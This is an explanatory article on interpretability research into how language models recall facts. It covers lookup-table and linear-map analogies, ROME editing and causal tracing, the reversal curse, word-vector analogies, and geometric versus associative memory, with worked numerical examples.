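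The five layers should have worked independently, but performance dropped when the researchers disrupted the connections between them, especially those from layer 2. The same neurons should also have mattered for every fact about a person. But when the researchers disabled neurons one at a time and tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another, except for two facts that were both years. Finally, the neurons that pass on the sport should have combined the two names themselves. For the median athlete, combining by these neurons accounted for only about 23 per cent of the effect, so earlier neurons must have done much of it. The researchers trust this test less because it was complicated and involved many subjective choices.

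Their second hypothesis was that the model hashes names, much as DeepSeek's Engram hashes runs of tokens. Pythia's early layers might turn "Michael Jordan" into a vector unlike the one for "Michael Smith", so that neurons in later layers can respond to the whole name. In the strong form of this hypothesis, the hashing layers contain no knowledge about athletes, so a probe trained to read the sport from those layers' output should do no better than chance.

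The probe was right about 50 per cent of the time even on the sum of the two name vectors, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy rose fairly steadily over the next layers, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. The strong form also can't explain why the earliest layers already responded differently to known and unknown names.

The evidence better supported a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the layers hash names but also contain some knowledge about them. The researchers measured how far each layer's output departed from the additive pattern in the Jordan and Duncan example. Most layers went 60 to 70 per cent of the way to eliminating this pattern, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for layers with shuffled weights, so training seems to have encouraged the scrambling. But the weaker hypothesis allows almost any mixture of hashing and knowledge, and the researchers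 admit that it is extremely hard to disprove.

One neuron, in layer 5, did look like an entry for a whole category, baseball players. When a random baseball player was compared with a random athlete from another sport, the neuron was more active for the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Fixing it at its average activation lowered the typical probability of the correct answer for baseball players from about 85 to 75 per cent (the loss rose from 0.167 to 0.284). But the neuron was also active at "External" in "External Links" and at "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

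The team gave up on a full explanation after six or seven person-months of work. In a later review, Nanda called the results fairly negative, although he still trusts the study more than most other work on factual recall.

### Why a table might have no readable steps

The researchers may have failed because there was little to find. In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's team argues that this is to be expected with pure memorisation, which they define as a task where earlier examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is.

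Researchers can usually understand an intermediate step in a network if it represents a property that many inputs share and that helps with the task. For example, a network that recognises objects might first detect vertical edges. A network that only memorises has no such properties to represent. If athletes' names shared properties that helped predict their sport, one could use them to guess the sport of an athlete one had never heard of, and the task would not be pure memorisation.

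We can still describe each neuron exactly by listing its activation for every name. For example, a neuron's activation might be 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's output is a sum of such lists, and training only has to make the total highest for the correct sport. This description is accurate, but it amounts to writing out the lookup table.

As the team points out, one can describe any network with a finite set of possible inputs in this way, even one that has learned a general rule. The description therefore can't show that a network is a lookup table unless one also knows that no better description exists, and the team's failure to find one is only weak evidence of that. They had no more success with small networks that had memorised random labels for pairs of numbers, where they knew there was no rule. This makes their explanation more plausible, but it doesn't prove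 it for Pythia.

The task with the athletes wasn't pure memorisation either, since the name vectors alone were enough for 50 per cent accuracy. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, suspected that a model linked tennis to the first name "Serena" alone, but basketball to the full name "Michael Jordan". Google DeepMind's team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, because adding an "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. Researchers can hope to understand the rules in such cases, even if the exceptions remain a lookup table.

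### Overwriting a fact

A reader of Nanda and colleagues' first post suggested retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport and seeing which weights changed. Nanda replied that this couldn't show whether training had edited the stored fact or added a new one elsewhere to cancel it. He has the same objection to ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

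Meng and colleagues first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

1. They run "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and save all the activations. The model answers "Seattle".
2. They run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one of the saved activations, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

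Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject when they process its last token.

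ROME changes W_2, the second matrix of one such layer. It treats this matrix as an associative memory, which returns a stored value vector when multiplied by the matching key. ROME's key is the activation pattern of all the layer's neurons together, unlike in the key-value formula for feed-forward layers, where each neuron has its own key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

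1. It computes the key k_s by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" after various random opening words.
2. It searches for a value v_new that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it there. The search also tries to preserve how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model doesn't lose track of what the Space Needle is.
3. It changes the matrix to

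W_new = W_2 + (v_new − W_2 k_s) uᵀ / (u · k_s)

where u = C⁻¹ k_s, and C is a matrix that records which keys are common in ordinary text. The added part has rank one because it is the product of a single column and a single row.

Multiplying W_new by k_s gives exactly v_new. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, by a fraction (u · k) / (u · k_s) of the full change. For example, with C ignored and k_s = (1, 0), the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the change. In a strict lookup table, this fraction would be zero for every other key. ROME uses C to keep changes to other stored pairs small, but it can't avoid them entirely.

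To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of false statements to edit into models. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the false answer was more probable than the true one, for the edited prompt and for rewordings of it. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not change.

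| Editing method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and did little damage to facts about similar subjects. They also affected longer texts that the model generated. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit.

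The last row shows a test of a stricter version of the table analogy, in which a fact depends on a few particular neurons. Dai and colleagues, who proposed these "knowledge neurons" in 2022, found that amplifying or suppressing them changed how strongly a model expressed the fact. But editing the weights of such neurons in GPT-2 XL had almost no effect. This fits the evidence that most neurons contribute to many predictions. The test isn't decisive, because Dai and colleagues developed their method for BERT, and the researchers who ran the comparison were promoting a rival method.

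### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. If it had, editing the layer where tracing locates a particular fact should work especially well for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly.

Stronger tracing results did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 worked for those facts too.

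The correlations were low partly because editing success varied so little. In every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. But success across so many layers is also a problem for the table analogy, since an engineer can write the new fact into any one of them without finding its entry. This is possible because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute.

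Supporters of ROME can reply that Meng and colleagues had already suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, so successful edits in several layers don't contradict their view. Meng and colleagues also found that edits carried over to new wordings best in the middle layers, the layers that tracing had identified on average. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the edited prompt, though they report that their conclusion also held for other measures. The two sets of results are compatible if tracing identifies a good region for editing facts in general but doesn't show where to edit any particular one.

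Hase and colleagues also tried an edit more like tracing, in which the model had to give the true answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results predicted the success of these edits to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Researchers also disagree about whether ROME removes the old fact. Nanda thinks it only inserts a "louder" fact that drowns out the old one, and Chughtai and colleagues cite a similar 2022 suggestion by Thibodeau. This would make sense if a model's answer is a sum of contributions, because a large enough new contribution can outweigh the old ones without removing them. ROME replaces what the edited layer returns for the subject, but it doesn't change the weights of the other layers, including any that contribute to the old answer.

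If an edit really changed what the model knows, it should also change what follows from the new fact. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should name a Paris airport as the nearest one. The scores for rewordings and similar subjects don't measure this. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME fails in a simpler case. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as before, and changing that requires a second edit.

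Later research has made it less clear that feed-forward layers are the right place to edit in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers matter most for recall in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more in Alibaba's Qwen models. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, editing methods that came after ROME, also rely on assumptions about where models store facts, so *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) checked those assumptions in a two-layer toy model before applying the methods to it. Tracing pointed to the first feed-forward layer. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, however, neither paper's finding can show which layer is best to edit.

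*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, still presents storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as two competing hypotheses. It also cites a 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues, which found that changing the keys in feed-forward layers is generally more effective than changing the values. In a lookup table, one would correct a wrong answer by changing the value, not the key.

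### The reversal curse

The need for a second edit resembles a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". For example, a model trained on text saying that the architect of the Halden Museum is Ingrid Voss (both names are invented) might correctly name the museum's architect but be unable to say which museum Voss designed.

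A one-way lookup table predicts this. If the fact is stored under the museum's name, looking up the architect's name won't find it. Chughtai and colleagues describe facts in language models as "asymmetric look up tables". Training on the sentence about the museum strengthens the layers that add information at the museum's name and the heads that extract the architect from it. Neither helps when the architect's name is the input. Modern models also use different matrices for embedding and unembedding, so recognising a name and producing it are separate tasks. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect and consider it only part of the answer.

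The table analogy also implies that a model which can state a fact in both directions has stored it twice, and that the two versions could disagree. They do disagree when an engineer uses ROME to change only one of them. Storing facts twice also takes up capacity. According to Jia and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size, and that models handle redundant facts inefficiently.

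But the analogy doesn't explain why training fails to create the second entry. Many facts appear in both directions in the training text, so a model could in principle learn that "A is B" usually implies "B is A". Part of the reason may be that the model is trained only to predict the next token from earlier ones. A sentence that mentions the museum first doesn't directly train the model to link the architect back to it. This concerns how the table is filled, and a table filled differently could easily have entries in both directions.

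The analogy also doesn't explain why models have much more trouble with reversed sentences than with reworded ones. A strict lookup table would need a separate entry for each wording as well as for each direction. Yet 96 per cent of ROME's edits carried over to new wordings, and one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. Chughtai and colleagues' distinction between recognising a name and producing it explains this better than exact keys do. A model can learn to recognise the same subject in many different sentences, but this doesn't teach it to produce the subject's name as an answer.

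## Is a relation between words a fixed map between their vectors?

In the mapping analogy, a model has one function for each relation instead of a separate entry for each fact. The simplest function adds the same vector to every input, as in the sum with Madrid, Spain and France. Researchers first tested this idea on word embeddings, older models that give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence it appears in.

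### King, man, woman and queen

The best-known example appears in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), by Mikolov and colleagues, who credit it to an earlier paper. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". This suggests that the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

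The usual test computes king − man + woman and picks the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. Most programs exclude "king", "man" and "woman" as answers, which can change the result. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) for "man", (1, 2) for "woman", (5, 1) for "king" and (5, 4) for "queen". The sum is (5, 2), which falls short of "queen" because the step from "man" to "woman" is shorter than the step from "king" to "queen". The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, and here it is 0.98 for "king" and 0.96 for "queen". The closest word is therefore "king", and the program picks "queen" only because it skips "king".

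This happens in real embeddings too. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed every word as an answer. The closest word was the third input word ("king" in the example) in 93 per cent of cases and the second ("woman") in 5 per cent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on a standard test set fell from 74 to 21 per cent when they lifted the ban on input words. The ban also distorted a well-known demonstration of bias, in which the program completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse". The ban had ruled out "doctor", which came first once it was allowed.

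Even with the ban, a correct answer may depend little on the arithmetic. For plurals, Linzen got 70 per cent right by ignoring the first two words and taking the nearest neighbour of the third, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Across all categories, the full method scored 60 per cent in one set of embeddings and the nearest neighbour 24 per cent, so the added vector does help. But a constant step should work equally well in reverse, and when Linzen reversed the problems about well-known capitals and their countries, accuracy fell from 90 to 53 per cent. A recent survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), reports that the method gets worse as the words in a relation become less similar.

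### Do transformers add a fixed vector?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found something similar in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers (*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, 2023). They gave the model the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. According to the logit lens, the leading token at the last position was "Poland" for several middle layers, then changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19 when the feed-forward layer added its output.

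Merullo and colleagues saved that output vector. They then ran the model on nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free" and substituted the saved vector for the outputs of the last few feed-forward layers. Nothing in this text concerns capitals, yet the model's top prediction became "Beijing". The saved vector came from a single question about Poland, so it could not have contained the answer for China.

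But the substitution often failed. The correct capital became the top prediction for 21.3 per cent of countries, although its average rank rose from about tenth to third. A vector for capitalising a word's first letter succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time, and one for the past tense only 7.8 per cent. In the larger GPT-J, the capitalising vector worked well, but the capital-city and past-tense vectors had weaker effects. These results show that a transformer can use a fixed vector for a relation, but not that it usually does.

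The switch from subject to answer also appeared mainly in one-to-one relations, where each subject has its own answer. Merullo and colleagues saw no sign of it when the model gave a person's nationality, a country's language or the kind of animal something is. This may be because adding the same vector to two others doesn't change the distance between them. Argentina and Mexico share the answer "Spanish", but one addition can't bring their vectors together. The model could still answer correctly if both ended up close enough to "Spanish".

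The switch also did not appear when the prompt already contained the answer. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and asked it for the colour of an object. Accuracy fell by 17 per cent when the model could copy the colour word from the prompt, but was only 1 per cent when it had to change "brown" to "Brown".

### One matrix for each relation

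Multiplying by a matrix can do what addition can't, because it can send different vectors to the same place. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a matrix and an added vector together could stand in for everything a transformer does between recognising a subject and giving an answer. Their approximation is

o ≈ βWs + b

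where s is the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and o is the last-layer vector from which the model produces the answer. W is a matrix, b a vector and β a single number. They call this a linear relational embedding.

Hernandez and colleagues derived W and b from the model itself rather than training them on correct answers. Let F be the model's own computation from s to o for a given relation, such as "plays the instrument". F is complicated, but it is nearly linear for small changes to s around one subject. They computed the matrix of its slopes there, called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in o changes with one number in s.

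1. They chose eight subjects with their answers, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet.
2. For each subject s_i, they ran a prompt that listed the other seven as examples and computed the Jacobian J_i.
3. They set W to the average of the eight Jacobians, and b to the average of F(s_i) − J_i s_i, the part of each output that the slopes leave over.

In a small example, s and o have two numbers each, and the numbers in o are the scores of "Rome" and "Paris". The map uses two landmarks instead of eight. The table gives each matrix row by row.

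| | Colosseum | Pantheon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject vector s | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | |
| Model's output F(s) | (5, −3) | (4, −1) | |
| Jacobian J | (1, 0), (−2, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | W = (1, 0), (−1, 0) |
| F(s) − Js | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | b = (3, 0) |

For the Eiffel Tower, s = (−1, 2), and multiplying by W gives (−1, 1). If β is 1, adding b gives (2, 1), and the map outputs "Rome". If β is 2, the result is (1, 2), and the map outputs "Paris". The second number in s doesn't affect the result, so the Louvre at (−1, 5) gets the same output as the Eiffel Tower.

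In the example, b pushes the output towards "Rome" for every landmark, and the slopes alone are too weak to overcome this. Real models have the same problem. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain that without β the part shared by all subjects dominates, so the map gives much the same answer for each of them. Hernandez and colleagues found that in GPT-J the output changed between two subjects about 2.5 times as much as W implied for athletes' sports, and about 4.2 times as much for capitals. They attribute the difference to layer normalisation, which hides changes in a vector's size. They used a β of 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, which raised the average score described below from 43 to 59 per cent. They chose this value because it worked well, so the finished map does not follow from the model's slopes alone.

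### Faithful but not necessarily correct

Hernandez and colleagues scored each map by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. This differs from correctness, because if the model wrongly places a landmark in Milan, a faithful map also gives "Milan". But they tested only facts that the model had right, so their faithfulness scores also measure correctness.

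They compared only the first token of each answer, which can inflate the score. Rohweder and colleagues found that when a more recent model answered where each of 91 people had studied, the first token was "University" for 54 of them. A map that always returned this token would look fairly faithful. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that predict the same token very often, as happens early in training.

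The tests on GPT-J covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of the relations. The table shows some of the 47 relations, with the number of different answers each has in the data. The last column gives the results of a test that edits the subject's vector.

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
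| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. They suggest that there are too many possible names for a model to encode linearly in one layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the relation between a Pokémon and its evolved form has only 44 different answers, fewer than the past tense has, yet its map matched the model's answers just 15 per cent of the time.

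Adding a fixed vector without W was much less faithful, which counts against the idea that a single addition is the general mechanism. Applying the same method to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it, was also much less faithful.

### Editing the subject

Faithfulness shows only an output match. To test for a causal match, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards and worked out how to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and computed

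Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They added Δs to the vector for Miles Davis and let the rest of the model run normally.

In the landmark example, W has no exact inverse because its output doesn't depend on the second number in s. The closest substitute, the pseudoinverse, turns an output change of (x, y) into a subject change of ((x − y)/2, 0). Suppose the model's own output for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 2). Changing it to the Colosseum's output, (5, −3), requires a change of (4, −5), so Δs is (4.5, 0). The edit changes only the number that encodes the location. Hernandez and colleagues used a similar substitute for real models because an exact inverse magnifies noise.

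Edits succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average across relations, and worked about as well as pasting in the other subject's whole vector. Relations with more faithful maps also had more successful edits. This is good evidence that the directions W picks out affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the map describes the model's whole computation, because edits often worked where the map did not. For chief executives, the edit succeeded 31 per cent of the time with a map that was only 6 per cent faithful. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the form of the inverse for each relation to maximise the edits' success.

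### Word forms

Linear maps work best for grammatical relations. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-J with an existing set of word pairs designed for testing analogies. They also tried using only Ws, without b and β.

| Relations | Ws alone | Full map |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as plurals | 90% | 95% |
| Facts and word meanings | 40% | 61% |

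For word forms, the matrix accounts for nearly all of the map's accuracy, and adding a vector without a matrix failed. For other relations, b contributes much more. In tests of Llama-7b in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Ws alone scored 56 per cent on plurals and the full map scored 68 per cent. On the typical colours of things, Ws alone scored 19 per cent, adding b to s scored 45 per cent, and the full map scored 70 per cent. This might mean that b often supplies likely answers, such as common colours, while the matrix distinguishes one subject from another.

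So word arithmetic does poorly on the plurals and verb forms that seemed to suit it, at least for vectors in the middle layers of these models. The maps that work for word forms are still simple, but they multiply a word's vector by a matrix instead of adding a fixed vector to it. Xia and Kalita did not test whether editing a vector with their maps changes the model's answer.

### Do different relations have different maps?

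If each relation had its own map, the map for one relation should fail on another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of all 47, which gives a 47 × 47 grid of scores. If the maps were specific, only the scores on the diagonal, where each map is applied to its own relation, would be high.

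Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 70 per cent on a different one. Christ and colleagues then extended the data to 79 relations, adding some that deliberately overlapped. The high scores now formed blocks. Maps for relations whose answers are countries worked on one another's subjects, even if one relation concerned capitals and another food. They conclude that such a map extracts a coarse property, "country of X", from whatever subject it receives. Some blocks had nothing to do with meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

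This weakens the claim that each relation has its own map. A model may correctly answer that a chef was born in Italy and works in France. But if the maps for "born in" and "works in" are interchangeable, both will return the same country for this chef, and at least one will be wrong. Each map extracts a country that is prominent in the chef's vector, without representing how the chef is related to that country.

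Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree or a character trait scored around 65 per cent on one another's relations, but guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 per cent. In the original 47 relations, most high scores came from maps tested on their own relations, so the blocks come largely from data designed to contain them. Christ and colleagues also scored their maps against the true answers rather than the model's, although they call this faithfulness too.

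The maps can also be compressed heavily. In GPT-J, each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them all with one small network, which reduces the subject, the relation and the answer to short vectors and combines these in a small shared block. If the short vectors have 50, 6 and 50 entries, for example, the network contains about 449,000 numbers. Networks with fewer than a million numbers performed better than the separate matrices.

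The comparison favours the network, because Christ and colleagues trained it on the correct answers, whereas the separate matrices came from the model's slopes. In the extended data, it averaged 42 per cent on subjects left out of training, compared with 30 per cent for always giving the relation's most common answer. It could produce maps for new relations only if they were close to ones it already had. In arithmetic, however, after training on relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", it produced maps for other operations that gave the right answer about 96 per cent of the time.

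### Reading what is already there

If the maps mostly extract properties from the subject's vector, one should be able to predict where they will succeed without knowing the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model in which the map for capitals was 87.5 per cent faithful and the map for fathers 7.5 per cent. They computed average slopes for prompts of the form "Russia is known for", using other subjects of the same type, and applied them to each subject's vector. They then checked how high the model's answer to a specific question, such as what the capital is, ranked in the result. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map, even though the method never used the relation.

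Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation looks linear mainly because the subject's vector already contains the answer. This fits the poor results for maps applied to raw embeddings, since the early layers have not yet added facts about the subject. One exception is the map for the gender of a first name, which does well although names are not "known for" their gender, probably because it only has to choose between two answers.

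A map applied only to the subject's vector also misses anything in the prompt that contradicts its answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had it complete the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2 per cent of the time. But when the researchers applied the relation's map to the vector at the last "England", the true answer ranked first in 54 per cent of cases. The map helped show what the vector contained, but it would have predicted the model's output poorly.

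A map returns an answer for any vector, including that of an unknown subject, for which a lookup table would return nothing. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The more linear the relation was, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining to give one. The correlations across 15 relations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. A map that supplies the made-up answers would explain this result, but Lu and colleagues did not show that one does. Linear relations also tend to have a few common answers, which are easy to guess, and the study's checks could not fully separate the two explanations.

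The mapping analogy therefore fits only the last part of recall, and only for some relations. In a limited range of layers, an affine map can approximate how the model extracts an answer from a subject's vector. When GPT-J recalled which sport an athlete plays, this range ran from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness dropped sharply. The map doesn't explain how earlier layers put the answer into the vector, and it works poorly on vectors those layers haven't yet processed.

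## Do memorised associations form a table or a geometry?

Linear maps can extract a country's capital from the country's vector mainly because the vector already contains the answer. But in the usual theory of how neural networks memorise, vectors are arbitrary labels, and the weights that connect them hold the knowledge. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this associative memory and contrasts it with geometric memory, in which the arrangement of the vectors holds the knowledge.

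### Two ways to store pairs

Suppose a model has to learn which items occur together, and write Φ(u) for the vector of item u. An associative memory scores the pair u and v by

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The vectors are unrelated, and the dot product of any two is close to zero, as it usually is for long random vectors. The matrix W is a sum with one term, Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ, for each pair in the training data. The score is therefore about 1 for a pair from the data and about 0 for any other. This is a lookup table in matrix form. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites a result that even a shallow transformer can store facts this way, and that the number it can store is nearly proportional to its parameter count.

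A geometric memory has no matrix in the middle. Its score is

Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

This is high only if the two vectors point in similar directions, so the model has to place items that occur together near each other. If A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be very far from C.

For example, suppose the training data pairs A with B, B with C, and C with D, and contains nothing else. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that geometric embeddings tend to follow the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which records the connections between items. For this chain, an eigenvector gives each item a number such that its differences from its neighbours add up to a fixed multiple of the number itself. One solution gives all four items the same number, which is useless for telling them apart. The next is approximately

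A = 0.92, B = 0.38, C = −0.38, D = −0.92

A's only neighbour is B, and A's value minus B's is 0.92 − 0.38 = 0.54, which is 0.59 times A's value. B's value minus A's is −0.54 and B's value minus C's is 0.76, which add up to 0.22, or 0.59 times B's value.

| Pair | In the training data | Associative score | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 1 | 0.35 |
| A and C | no | 0 | −0.35 |
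| A and D | no | 0 | −0.85 |

In the geometry, A and D are furthest apart, although no training example pairs them. The associative memory gives A and C the same score as A and D. One could work out the order of the chain from its stored pairs by following them one link at a time, whereas the geometry directly shows that A is closer to C than to D. But a model needs more than one number per item to store the pairs themselves, because the product of the numbers for B and C is negative even though they occurred together.

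### The path-star task

A large path-star graph is like a railway hub with 10,000 separate lines, each with the same number of stops. The task is to list the route from the hub to the last stop on a given line. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed it to make models trained to predict the next token fail. In their version, each prompt lists all the connections in a new network, and transformers choose a line at random even when the network is small.

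Noroozizadeh and colleagues had a 12-layer transformer memorise a fixed network. They trained it on every connection between neighbouring stops, in both directions, and on the complete routes of 75 per cent of the lines. They then tested it on the remaining lines, whose complete routes it had never seen. On networks of up to 50,000 stops, accuracy on these routes was as high as 100 per cent. With 10,000 lines, a random guess at the first stop would be right 0.01 per cent of the time.

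The first stop is the hard part, because after that each stop has only one continuation. With a lookup table, the model would have to look up the neighbour of the last stop, then that stop's neighbour, and so on back to the hub, all before writing anything. Learning to do this should be very hard if the only training signal is whether the final answer is right. A procedure with one wrong step scores no better than one with every step wrong, so the score gives no information about what to fix. With ten candidate operations per step, there would be 10,000 possible procedures for four steps and a billion for nine. Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition, since existing proofs mostly show only that some task of this general type is hard.

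Yet the model learned the first stop even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained it on no other part of the routes. A geometry would explain this. If all the stops on a line have similar embeddings, the model only has to pick the hub's neighbour whose embedding is most similar to the last stop's, which takes one comparison however long the line is. In the trained models, the first and last stops of a line had more similar embeddings than stops on different lines. When they froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the model failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. With trainable embeddings, accuracy began to rise within a couple of thousand passes.

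### Why not a table?

A table also fits the training data, so it is not obvious why a model would arrange its vectors this way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations.

- **Training on routes might force the arrangement.** But it also appeared in models trained only on single connections. Such a model could then learn first stops well enough to get many unseen lines right, although its accuracy soon collapsed again.
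- **The model might have no room for a table.** But small networks with frozen embeddings memorised all the connections in small graphs. With trainable embeddings, the geometry appeared even without weight decay and dropout, two common techniques that discourage networks from memorising.
- **A table might take longer to learn.** But in wide networks, training found a table in two steps and needed 100 or more to produce a geometry.
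- **A geometry might be more compact.** But when a graph has about as many connections as items, as here, the table takes up at most about twice as much space.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues have a partial answer for a simpler model, which embeds an item and immediately unembeds it with the same matrix, so it has no W in which to store a table. Its vectors settled on the few eigenvectors that describe the overall shape of the graph, even when they had room for many more. The resulting geometry was cleaner than the transformer's, and the researchers suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory. It is still an open question why a deeper network that could use a table ends up with a geometry.

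A network doesn't always learn a geometry. In one experiment, a small network learned a pure table when its embeddings had larger starting values and the learning rate was low. The large transformers also failed at the route task when their training data gave each connection only in the outward direction, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues relate to the reversal curse.

All of these experiments used meaningless symbols and small or medium-sized models trained from scratch. In language, a name may span several tokens, and text describes relationships in many ways. Tests of whether language models can combine two memorised facts without writing out the intermediate step have had mixed results. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also accept that the associative view is enough for unrelated facts.

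### Geometry from word counts

Word embeddings offer a better understood example of geometry, because researchers can derive it from counts of which words occur near each other. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) describes Levy and Goldberg's 2014 result for a common version of word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" example. This method implicitly factorises a matrix of such counts, which means that it finds vectors whose dot products approximate the matrix's entries. Apart from a constant, each entry is the pointwise mutual information of two words,

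PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is how often i and j occur close together. If "ski" and "December" each had a frequency of one in a thousand, chance alone would bring them together once in a million. If they actually occurred together four times in a million, their PMI would be log 4, or about 1.4.

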